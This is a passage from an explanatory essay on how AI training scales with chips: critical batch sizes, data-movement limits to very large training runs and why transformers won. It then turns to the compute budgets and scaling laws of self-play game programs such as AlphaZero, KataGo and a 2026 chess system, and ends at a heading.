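| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
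|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |
| 100 million | 10,100 | 1.01 trillion |

Suppose the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that each step takes the same time. Increasing the batch from 100,000 to 1 million tokens cuts training time by 82% and multiplies the computation by 1.8. The next tenfold increase in chips cuts the time by only 45% and multiplies the computation by 5.5.

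McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from 20, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million, for agents playing the five-a-side video game Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound because a full set of runs would have been too expensive. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude. Both the noise scale and the critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during training, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays about the same.

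### Does it grow with the model or with the data?

If larger models could use larger batches, developers could add chips as they scaled up. The 2018 experiments suggested that the noise scale depends on the loss and not directly on model size. But larger models usually also train on more data, which makes the effects of model size and data hard to separate.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated them by training language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They used a stricter definition of the critical batch size, the point at which a model needs 20% more data than with the best batch size. When model and data grew together, an eightfold larger model had a critical batch size about 2.7 times as large. With the amount of data held fixed, their fit gives an increase of only 20%. Making the model wider had the same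 effect as making it deeper. For a model of 302 million parameters trained on *D* tokens, they found

critical batch size ≈ 22.9 × *D*^0.47 tokens

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found almost the same exponent with a different dataset, learning-rate schedule and measurement method. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of training data.

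In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size at different points in a training run. They took checkpoints of the open models OLMo 1B and 7B, continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. This critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, so the noise scale seems a poor guide for modern language models, though the critical batch size remains useful. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps by starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, and reached a slightly lower loss than the original run.

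It is unclear how that plateau fits with square-root growth, and Merrill and colleagues leave the question open. One measurement describes a moment in training, while the other describes a whole run.

Recent work challenges the trade-off formula more than the role of data. The formula implies that smaller batches always need less data, but Zhou, Huang and colleagues found in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) that this fails when the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, stays constant, as it does for most of many current runs. Small batches were ahead at first, but larger ones later reached the same loss with less data. Raising the batch size in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower loss than keeping it at 4 million.

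Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a scaling law with separate terms for batch size and number of training steps. Under this law, the best batch size grows as the 0.57 power of the amount of training data and doesn't depend on model size. That independence is built into the formula, so the fit alone is weak evidence for it, but the result closely matches an earlier direct fit to the same runs.

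The constant in these laws is less certain than the exponent. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), models trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The formula from Zhang and colleagues predicts a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. A different training method may have raised the critical size.

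Square-root growth in the critical batch size is too slow to keep up with the number of chips. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much computation to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. The critical batch size grows only about threefold, but the developer needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time, so each chip gets about 3% as many tokens per step as before. The run also has 3.4 times as many steps, so each step has to be 3.4 times as fast.

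When training time is short, smaller models trained on more data can be the better choice, because more data allows larger batches. Bergsma and colleagues found that, with large batches, models of 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter did better in both computation and estimated time than models of 610 million parameters trained on 20. Their time estimate assumes that each step takes longer in proportion to model size. If developers could split each step perfectly across chips, larger models trained on less data would finish sooner.

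### The minimum duration of a step

Adding chips cannot make a training step arbitrarily short, because the layers run one after another in both the forward and backward passes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could be under this constraint. Their basic case has a model with 100 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter. They found that even a tiny matrix multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, and assumed 9 microseconds to allow for messages between chips.

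The absolute limit follows in a few steps:

1. Each layer has two matrix multiplications in a row in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With 100 layers, a training step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model sees about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for 440 trillion parameters.
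4. By the factor-of-six rule, that takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Adding chips can't raise this limit. It grows with the square of the batch size and the square of the training time, and falls with the square of the number of layers. Real models of that size would probably have more layers and larger batches than the basic case, but these affect the limit only through the ratio of batch size to number of layers.

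Adding chips eventually makes training inefficient, because each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it has to move. In simulations of H100 clusters, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once training runs reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ordinary models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have been about 100 times the size of the largest at the time, and would need at least 2.6 million H100s running for three months. The simulations ignore chip failures, so real clusters would probably do worse.

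Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated what could move the threshold for ordinary models:

| Change | Efficient up to (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All GPUs linked as fast as those within a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and delays ten times shorter | 9 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size growing as about the cube root of compute | 3 × 10³³ |

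The last row matters most because it needs no new hardware. In the baseline simulation, the batch grows only as the sixth root of compute. DeepSeek had reported growth closer to the cube root, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider optimistic. If the batch grows as the square root of the amount of data, it grows as roughly the fourth root of compute, which is between the two. Putting the exponent from Zhang and colleagues into the paper's simplified formula gives a threshold of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and an absolute limit of about 2 × 10³³ FLOP.

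Money may run out first. At the rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### A million chips and ten million parameters

Small networks reach these limits much sooner. Suppose someone has a million Ironwood chips and wants to train a network of 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens. One chip at 40% utilisation could do this in 13 seconds.

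By the formula from Zhang and colleagues, the critical batch size is about 180,000 tokens, so more than 80% of the chips wouldn't get even one token per step. An Ironwood needs about 3,800 tokens to overlap its gradient exchange fully with computation, so only 48 chips could work efficiently. This extrapolates the formula below the range of the experiments, but even if the true critical batch size were ten times as large, fewer than 500 chips could work efficiently. Splitting the network itself wouldn't help much either, because it would have only about seven layers, each with enough weights to fill only 22 blocks of 256 by 256.

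The run would take about 1,300 steps of at least 0.25 milliseconds each, or a third of a second in all, which is 40 times as fast as one chip. By the 2018 formula, even an unlimited batch size could reduce the number of steps by only another factor of six, so a million chips could train this network at most about 240 times as fast as one.

The owner could use the chips to train a larger network instead. In three months at 40% utilisation, a million Ironwoods perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to train a model of 8 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter.

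Extra chips can also train many small networks separately, for example to compare settings. The runs that Schaipp reanalysed had taken nearly a million GPU-hours, spread over many models and batch sizes. Such comparisons can find a better training recipe, but they don't make any single run faster.

The chips can also generate training data, for example through self-play. They can generate separate games or texts in parallel, so a million Ironwood chips at 40% utilisation could evaluate the small network 46 trillion times per second. More data raises the critical batch size, which lets training use more chips.

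### Why parallel architectures won

A recurrent network, such as the LSTMs on the first TPU, processes a text one token at a time, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 sequential steps. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text together because the whole text is known in advance. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text.

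Recurrent networks also need larger batches. Each time the chip reads a weight, it can use it for only one token per text. To use each weight 316 times per read, an Ironwood would need 316 texts at once, or 1.3 million tokens. With a critical batch size of 10 million tokens, about eight chips could work efficiently, compared with about 2,600 for a transformer trained with data parallelism. (Keeping the weights in on-chip memory would reduce the difference.)

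According to Jouppi and colleagues, transformers made up 21% of Google's workload within 15 months of the paper that introduced them. Recurrent networks now account for less than 0.5%.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker uses examples from early computer science to argue that this lottery can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. Specialised chips make the problem worse because they speed up some lines of research but not others.

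TPUs run transformers well, but their basic design is older. TPU v2 was already well under way in May 2016, according to Jouppi and colleagues, so Google didn't build it around transformers. This only partly answers Hooker, who argues that researchers choose ideas that suit the chips they already have, because such choices would produce architectures newer than their hardware. Comparing architectures at equal computation instead of equal training time would be a better test. Some of transformers' advantage also has little to do with any company's design choices, since any machine built from many processors favours work that can be divided among them.

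### What highly parallel networks can't compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that this design limits what a transformer can compute. The proof covers transformers in which the number of bits used for each internal number grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Everything such a transformer can compute in one forward pass belongs to TC⁰, which is roughly the class of problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a constant number of steps, however long the input. The paper suggests that any architecture parallel enough for massive scaling is likely to have similar limits, but it proves this only for transformers.

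Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is a standard example of a problem that most complexity theorists believe lies outside TC⁰. A recurrent network can solve it by remembering the current order and updating it after each swap. If the theorists are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would eventually fail as the series got longer.

The theorem doesn't establish how long the series must be for the limit to apply, so the limit may matter little for short inputs. A language model can also get around it by writing down the order after each swap, because each new token adds a forward pass. But those passes have to run one after another, which requires the slow, memory-bound generation that transformers avoid during training.

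## How self-play turns computing power into training data

Self-play can use many chips at once even with a small network, because the games can run independently. AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind presented in December 2017, used thousands of TPUs in this way. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with no knowledge except the rules.

### The AlphaZero loop

Actors play games with the current network, and a learner updates the network from those games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe this loop:

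1. The network reads a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and a prediction of the result (the value). The value runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the actor runs a tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the actor uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line.
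3. The actor plays one of the moves, favouring those that the search visited most. When the game ends, it stores each position with the visit counts from its search and the final result.
4. The learner draws random batches of stored positions. It trains the policy to match the visit counts and the value to match the results.
5. The actors load the new weights and use them in further games.

At each point in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest score:

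score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value found for the move so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is the number of visits to the move and *N* is the number of visits to the position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Score |
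|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.15 |

The next simulation tries B, although the network gave A a higher probability. If B keeps doing well, it might receive 500 of the 800 visits. The learner would then train the network to give B a probability of 62.5% instead of 30%.

The program can learn from its own games because the search finds better moves than the network does alone. The difference was very large in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which played only Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated it at 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. (On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of games.)

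### Why playing costs more than learning

A search of 800 simulations needs about 800 forward passes. Each pass takes two operations for each use of a weight, so the search takes about 1,600. Training once on the resulting position takes six operations for each use. Producing a training position therefore takes about 267 times as much arithmetic as training on it once.

Actors only run inference, so they can use chips that can't train networks, such as the first TPU. They also communicate much less than the chips in data-parallel training. An actor occasionally receives new weights and sends back finished games, and a chess game amounts to a few thousand numbers.

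Keeping each chip busy is hard because a search is mostly sequential. Each simulation depends on the values that earlier ones found, so a single game naturally supplies one position at a time. To supply more, a program can play many games at once on the same chip. It advances each game until that game needs an evaluation, sends the waiting positions to the chip as one batch, and resumes the games when the results arrive. Because the games are independent, batching their positions doesn't weaken the play.

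AlphaGo Zero's search evaluated positions in batches of 8, taken from several search threads in one game. That was enough to keep the first TPU busy. CNN0, which was probably AlphaGo's network, also had a batch size of 8.

GPUs gained from much larger batches. In *ELF OpenGo*, Facebook's open version of AlphaZero, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that throughput on Nvidia V100s rose almost in proportion to batch size up to 16 positions, and still rose significantly up to 128. To fill these batches, they ran 32 self-play workers on each GPU. Small batches probably left many of the GPU's processors idle and lost much of the time to the fixed delay in starting each step. Memory bandwidth can't be the main reason, since evaluating even one Go position reuses each weight often enough that loading weights doesn't limit a V100.

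Some later systems put the whole loop on one GPU. *Pgx* (2023), a set of game simulators that run on accelerators, includes an AlphaZero-style program that alternates between playing and learning. It plays 1,024 games as one batch, with 32 simulations per move.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero ran on

AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play and 64 second-generation TPUs to learn. For each game, the learner took 700,000 steps with batches of 4,096 positions. The two DeepMind papers from 2017 give these figures:

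| | AlphaGo Zero, short run | AlphaZero, chess | AlphaZero, shogi | AlphaZero, Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games | 4.9 million | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Time per move | 0.4 s | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.2 s |
| Simulations per second | 4,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

The last row follows from the two above it. For AlphaZero, that row is also the speed of a single TPU, because the machine that played its matches had four TPUs and evaluated exactly four times as many positions per second (80,000 in chess, 40,000 in shogi and 16,000 in Go).

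The number of games provides a second check. In chess, the 5,000 TPUs finished about 1,360 games per second, or one game per TPU every 3.7 seconds. At 20,000 evaluations per second, each TPU could do about 74,000 evaluations per game. That is enough for 92 moves with 800 simulations each, counting both players' moves, which is a believable length for a chess game. The same calculation gives 113 moves for shogi and 146 for Go, which is rather short for Go even if the program resigned lost games early.

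These speeds mean that the TPUs were running at well over half their peak speed. AlphaZero's network had about 24 million weights in its main convolutional layers. Evaluating a chess position uses each weight 64 times, once per square, with a multiplication and an addition each time. One evaluation therefore takes about 3 billion operations, and 20,000 evaluations per second take 60 trillion, or two thirds of the chip's peak. Go used about three quarters of the peak, compared with 13% for Google's MLP0 network.

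Over the nine hours of chess training, the actors made about 3.2 trillion evaluations. Their games contained roughly 4 billion positions, while the learner's batches held 2.9 billion, so the average position was used in less than one update. Playing took almost 400 times as much arithmetic as learning.

In the final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report two different figures, 16 second-generation TPUs for learning and 13 days of training for Go. The TPU counts may differ only because of how the chips were counted, since Google mounted four of them on a board. The Go result probably comes from a new run, because AlphaZero took 30 hours instead of 8 to overtake an older version of AlphaGo.

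### AlphaGo Zero didn't train on four TPUs

The finished AlphaGo Zero program played its matches on four TPUs. During training, the learner alone used 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers, and DeepMind didn't state what hardware played the training games. People often mistakenly say that the program learned Go in three days on four TPUs. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, could give that impression because it mentions the four TPUs and the three days of self-play in the same sentence.

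*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an outside estimate, calculates that playing 4.9 million games in three days would take 1,595 machines, at 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move. It assumes four TPUs per machine, which gives 6,380 TPUs and a rental cost of about $3 million.

That estimate is probably four times too high, because AlphaGo Zero's training speed of 4,000 simulations per second matches that of one TPU in AlphaZero's Go training, which used a network of the same size. If so, about 1,600 TPUs would have been enough. Four TPUs would have needed more than three years to play the same games.

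### ELF OpenGo and KataGo

ELF OpenGo, a close copy of AlphaZero for Go, used 2,000 V100 GPUs to generate self-play games and 8 to train the network on them. It reached superhuman strength in 9 days, and the full 16-day run produced about 20 million games. An early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

More learner GPUs wouldn't have helped, because the learner would have taken more steps on the same number of games. The actors produced about 13 games for every learner step, and Tian and colleagues found that training suffered when this ratio fell well below 10, probably because the network overfitted to the games it had.

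Tian and colleagues also showed how much it matters to keep the actors playing. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win 55% of 400 test games before the actors could use it. In ELF's implementation of AlphaGo Zero, the actors also discarded unfinished games whenever a new network arrived. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated its network continuously. Tian and colleagues trained a small network each way for 12 hours, and the one trained AlphaZero's way beat the other 100 games to 0.

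In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained KataGo for 19 days on at most 28 V100 GPUs. At first 16 of them played games, and later 24 did, while one or two trained the network and two tested new versions. After 4.2 million games, KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF and had used about a fiftieth of the computation in training.

Much of the gain came from getting more information out of each game. A game gives only one result for training the value, so it helps to play more games with shallow searches. The policy needs deep searches, because a shallow one rarely departs from the network's initial prediction. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its moves and used only those as training positions, playing the rest quickly. It was also trained to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, which helped identify where the network had misjudged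 a position.

Wu removed six groups of improvements from KataGo one at a time in two-day runs. Each group made training 1.25 to 1.65 times as fast, and the six speedups multiply to about 9. Wu thinks this underestimates their effect, because several were still becoming more useful when the runs ended. Wu also suspects that better infrastructure explains part of the remaining factor of 5 or 6. It probably explains little, because KataGo used less network computation and less GPU time than ELF, about 50 times less of both, so its GPUs were not doing much more work per hour than ELF's.

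*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of the later KataGo networks at over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the first run.

### Eight GPUs for two and a half days

The most detailed recent account of this kind of system is from September 2026. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program from random weights on one machine with eight RTX 4070 SUPER GPUs, which are consumer graphics cards. The run took 2.5 days and cost $43.20 in rent, not counting the experiments that led up to it. It produced 3.25 million games and about 100 billion simulations, which Braun calls searches. (The second figure is an estimate, based on 209 million stored positions and an assumed 500 searches for each.)

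That works out at about 60,000 searches per GPU per second, three times the rate of AlphaZero's TPUs in chess, although with a much smaller network. The learner used each position about four times, so playing took about 40 times as much arithmetic as learning, compared with almost 400 times for AlphaZero.

Braun rated the program in matches against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, limiting how many positions Stockfish could search per move. A published calibration assigns an Elo rating to each limit. On this scale, the program reached 1,658 without search, 2,925 with 1,000 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000, which would take an estimated five seconds or less. Each match had only 100 games, so even if the calibration is exact, the top rating has a 95% interval of 3,206 to 3,297.

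Each GPU ran four actors, and each actor played 512 games at once, for a total of 16,384 games. Batches held up to 320 positions. Braun measured how much several changes to this system helped:

| Change | What became faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better batching and host code, all CPU cores | whole search | 1.2 times |
| The same change with only 24 CPU cores | whole search | 2.3 times |
| Optimised 16-bit inference software | network evaluation | 1.9 times |
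| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | network evaluation | 1.3 times |

The first two rows measure how much the CPU held up the GPU. The CPU follows the search trees, updates the boards and prepares each batch. Braun wrote this part in C++, reused memory buffers and let the CPU prepare one batch while the GPU evaluated another. The average batch grew from 141 to 222 positions, and the actors used 20 CPU cores instead of 53. The same change helped more when fewer cores were available, because the GPUs had been waiting for work much more often.

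Search was 39% slower with two actors per GPU than with four, even though the batches were full, because there was less CPU work to overlap with the GPU's.

The gain from 8-bit arithmetic was 14% for the small network that began the run and 39% for the larger one that finished it. Braun also had to design the network for 8-bit arithmetic, because when an ordinary trained network was rounded to 8 bits, its preferred move stayed the same in at most 26% of positions. The final design limited the size of the intermediate results and simulated the rounding during training.

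One failure in this step was hard to notice. After each block of training, the system loaded new weights into an inference program compiled earlier. The software reported success, but the loaded network's predictions no longer matched those of the trained network. Throughput was unaffected, so only comparing the two networks' predictions could reveal the fault.

### When less search doesn't mean faster learning

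Since playing takes nearly all the arithmetic, Braun tried to speed up training by cutting search. A small predictor stopped a search when further simulations seemed unlikely to matter. It skipped about 14% of the search, which would have made the loop about 16% faster if search had been the bottleneck throughout. The loop sped up by only 3%, and the experiment couldn't detect any effect on playing strength.

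Braun's explanation is that the actors and the learner ran at the same time, so much of the skipped search had not been delaying anything. The actors and the learner also competed for the same GPUs. In a separate benchmark, having all 32 actors rather than 16 play during training nearly halved the learner's speed but shortened the full cycle only from 113 to 111 seconds.

KataGo's mix of deep and shallow searches also did not help in chess. Chess games are shorter than Go games, so self-play already produced plenty of results, and the shallow searches used 43% of the search work on positions that mostly went unused in training. The mix also left batches underfilled. When the shallow searches finished, only about 128 of 512 games still needed evaluations, and the average batch had 86 positions out of a possible 320.

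A program can fill such gaps by evaluating several positions from the same tree at once. The search then has to choose each new line of moves before it knows the results of the others. Braun measured the effect with 1,000 searches per move:

| Positions evaluated at once in each tree | Elo | Match time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,823 | 18.1–18.5 |
| 4 | 2,804 | 3.4–3.8 |
| 16 | 2,778 | 1.3–1.8 |

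The losses of 19 and 45 points are within the uncertainty of the matches, but evaluating 16 positions at once led to a loss of about 235 points when the search was shallow, at 100 searches per move.

Searching one tree in parallel is worthwhile in a timed match, where there is only one game and the eleven-fold speedup leaves time for far more search. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 searches raised the program's rating by about 190 points, much more than the 45 it might lose by searching in parallel. In self-play, other games can fill the batch without that loss, so searching one tree in parallel makes sense only when there aren't enough games.

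Games generated with less computation can also be worse training data. An earlier version of Braun's system searched less in very long games and left their final positions out of training, so the network never learned to finish won games. About 30% of games reached the move limit without a result, and the system labelled them with unreliable guesses from shallow searches. Those labels made the next network worse at finishing games too.

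### Was it the chips or the algorithm?

A few days after AlphaZero's first results, Current Analysis' *The Chess Dominance of Google's AlphaZero Teaches Us More About Chips* (2017) concluded that the result was "all about the chips". AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on 5,000 TPUs. The four TPUs it used in the match would have taken about seven months to play the same training games. ELF OpenGo supports this reading, since it closely copied the method and still needed 2,000 GPUs.

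The match was also uneven. The Chessprogramming wiki mentions a possible hardware advantage and criticism of the 2017 playing conditions, which gave each program a fixed minute per move. DeepMind addressed part of this criticism with a new 1,000-game match under more usual time limits, which AlphaZero won with 155 wins and 6 losses. The hardware still differed, as both programs had 44 CPU cores but AlphaZero also had four TPUs, which Stockfish couldn't have used.

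Defenders of the algorithm point out that AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish, 60,000 per second against about 60 million (DeepMind, 2018), and it won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. This is good evidence that its network judged positions well, but not that it used less computation. At 3 billion operations per evaluation, AlphaZero was doing about 180 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Judging by the Intel server CPU that Google compared with the first TPU, Stockfish's 44 cores could do about 6 trillion at most. AlphaZero could therefore do more arithmetic than Stockfish even in a tenth of the time.

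AlphaGo Zero is better evidence for the algorithm, because its opponent also ran on TPUs. Using 4 TPUs against 48, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained four network designs on the same set of games. Changing to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised the rating by over 600 Elo. Combining the policy and value in one network added about 600 more.

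In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky takes AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence that a simple, well-designed architecture can outdo centuries of accumulated human knowledge. He acknowledges that other groups might be unable to copy it because they lacked TPUs or DeepMind's rare expertise. Facebook had a superhuman version about six months later, which suggests that expertise was not the main obstacle for a company with 2,000 GPUs available.

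The algorithm better explains why AlphaZero could learn to play so well, and the chips explain why it took hours instead of months or years. More TPUs would not have improved Stockfish. But the 2017 algorithm used so much computation that DeepMind could hardly have tried it often enough to get it working without thousands of chips. KataGo then showed that much of that computation was avoidable. It ran on the same model of GPU as ELF, so better chips can't explain its fiftyfold reduction in computation.

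Comparisons with AlphaZero are much less certain, because neither KataGo nor Braun's program has a measured rating against it. AlphaZero used 45,000 TPU-hours for chess self-play, and Braun's whole run took 480 GPU-hours. This 94-fold difference doesn't measure a gain in efficiency, because the two programs were tested against very different opponents. Braun's program was about level with Stockfish 13 when Stockfish was limited to searching 200,000 positions per move. AlphaZero's opponent in the 2018 match was an older and weaker version of Stockfish, but it searched that many positions in about 3 milliseconds.

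## How large a network to use when compute also pays for the games

In self-play, a larger network makes every game take more compute, because the program evaluates the network hundreds of times for each move. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to divide it between a larger network and more games. In experiments on two small board games, the best use of ten times the compute was a network about four times as large and a little over twice as many evaluations. The evidence for this rule is good in those games, but it doesn't show whether AlphaZero's network was too small.

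### What the budget has to cover

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, write the compute for self-play as a product:

compute = *S* × *T* × *F* × *D*

*S* is the number of training steps, *T* the number of searches per move, *F* the operations in one evaluation of the network and *D* the number of new positions played per step. These terms leave out the learner's own arithmetic because it is much smaller.

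In one set of experiments, a full run had 10,000 steps, with about 6,550 new positions per step and 300 searches per move, or about 20 billion evaluations. A fully connected network with 100,000 parameters takes about 200,000 operations per evaluation, so the run uses about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. With 200,000 parameters, the same compute would allow only 10 billion evaluations. The developer could then generate half as many positions, which gives the network less to learn from, or keep the same number of positions and run 150 searches for each, but shallower searches improve less on the network's own choice of moves.

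A larger network can still be worth the extra compute. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks played better than smaller ones trained on the same number of positions.

### Scaling laws from Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros trained agents to play Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. The networks were fully connected, with hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run with six random seeds and calculated Elo ratings from matches within a pool of 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

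An Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength. If one player has strength *a* and the other *b*, the first has an expected score of *a* / (*a* + *b*), and a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. Strength followed power laws with these exponents:

| Relationship | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Strength with parameters, after full training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Strength with compute, at the best size | 0.55 | 0.55 |
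| Best size with compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

A tenfold increase in parameters added about 350 Elo, and a tenfold increase in compute added about 220. Both trends continued until the agents were close to perfect play.

The third exponent follows from the other two. If strength grows as *N*^0.88 with the number of parameters *N*, and as *C*^0.55 with compute *C* when the size is right, then at the right size

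*N*^0.88 ∝ *C*^0.55, so *N* ∝ *C*^(0.55 / 0.88) ≈ *C*^0.62

Combining the two laws assumes that stopping training early lowers a network's rating by about the same number of Elo points at every size. This assumption is needed because the first law describes fully trained networks, but the best runs for a given budget stopped while the network was still improving quickly. It seems to hold here, since the predicted slope matched the sizes of the best agents.

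With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 (10^0.62) times as large, which leaves enough compute for about 2.4 (10 / 4.2) times as many evaluations. With a hundred times the compute, the figures are about 17 and 5.8. Every run used 300 searches per move, so all the extra evaluations went into playing more positions. The experiments therefore don't show how best to divide evaluations between more positions and deeper searches.

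### Were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero too small?

When Neumann and Gros extended their line to the compute DeepMind had used, the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were much smaller than it predicted. If the law applied to them, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better for the same training compute. DeepMind's training curves offer some support, because they end in long stretches with little improvement, whereas the best runs in the small games stopped long before improvement slowed that much. But a curve can also flatten for other reasons, such as a lower learning rate.

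The extrapolation spans a millionfold increase in compute. By the formula above, the largest runs in the small games took about 10¹⁶ FLOP, while AlphaZero's chess self-play took about 10²². Over that range, a small error in the exponent greatly changes the predicted size. Neumann and Gros also tried Oware, an African game of moving seeds between pits, and got an exponent of 0.49 instead of 0.62, which changes the predicted size by a factor of six. With the Oware exponent, DeepMind's networks are still below the best size, but by much less. That exponent is doubtful, though, because the Oware agents had not finished improving.

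Another problem is that the comparison measures size by parameter count. AlphaZero's convolutional network reused its weights at every point of the board, so it did as much arithmetic per evaluation as a fully connected network with 361 times as many parameters in Go and 64 times as many in chess. Measuring size by arithmetic would therefore remove the whole shortfall in Go and most of it in chess. It isn't clear which measure is better, since the number of parameters also limits how much a network can store.

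Neumann and Gros acknowledge that Go, chess and shogi are much larger games than the ones they studied, and that the type of network may matter. Their fitted line therefore can't show that DeepMind's networks were too small. Training several sizes of convolutional network on Go with the same compute budget would be a convincing test.

DeepMind also had a reason to prefer smaller networks, since AlphaZero had limited time per move in a match. With a network that needed a hundred times as much compute per position, it would have examined about 600 positions per second instead of 60,000. Neumann and Gros tested this trade-off by giving fully trained Connect Four agents equal compute per move, so that smaller networks searched more. Strength rose with network size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend. With less compute per move, this shortfall began at smaller network sizes.

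### When larger networks play worse

In Oware and Checkers, larger networks eventually played worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) traces this to the positions that come up most often in training. In both games, players capture pieces until few are left, so many different matches end in the same nearly empty positions. In Connect Four and Pentago, the number of possible positions keeps growing as play continues, and nearly all the common ones are openings.

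The larger Oware networks predicted results better than small ones in late positions but worse in early ones. The largest network improved on early positions at first, then got worse on them late in training. The gain in late positions is worth less than the loss in early ones, because search can handle the endgame even with a poor network, while openings require accurate evaluation. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets openings because its estimates of them keep changing as play improves, whereas the value of a nearly finished game stays fixed.

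The explanation fits the measurements but isn't proven. Removing late turns from the training data did not solve the problem. In 2022, the same researchers had suspected that the cause was how their program represented the Oware board. On a toy problem where large networks had similar trouble, they trained well once each new network had to beat the current one before it could generate games. The proposed cause should affect chess and Go less, since their games often end with many pieces still on the board.

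Larger networks can also fall behind temporarily. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) compared two network sizes in Craftax, a single-player game of exploration and combat. The larger network was better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. In the middle stage, agents were learning to enter a dungeon and giving up fights they no longer needed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing one skill with another takes little extra capacity, so the smaller network gained more from seeing more data.

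### Training more or searching more

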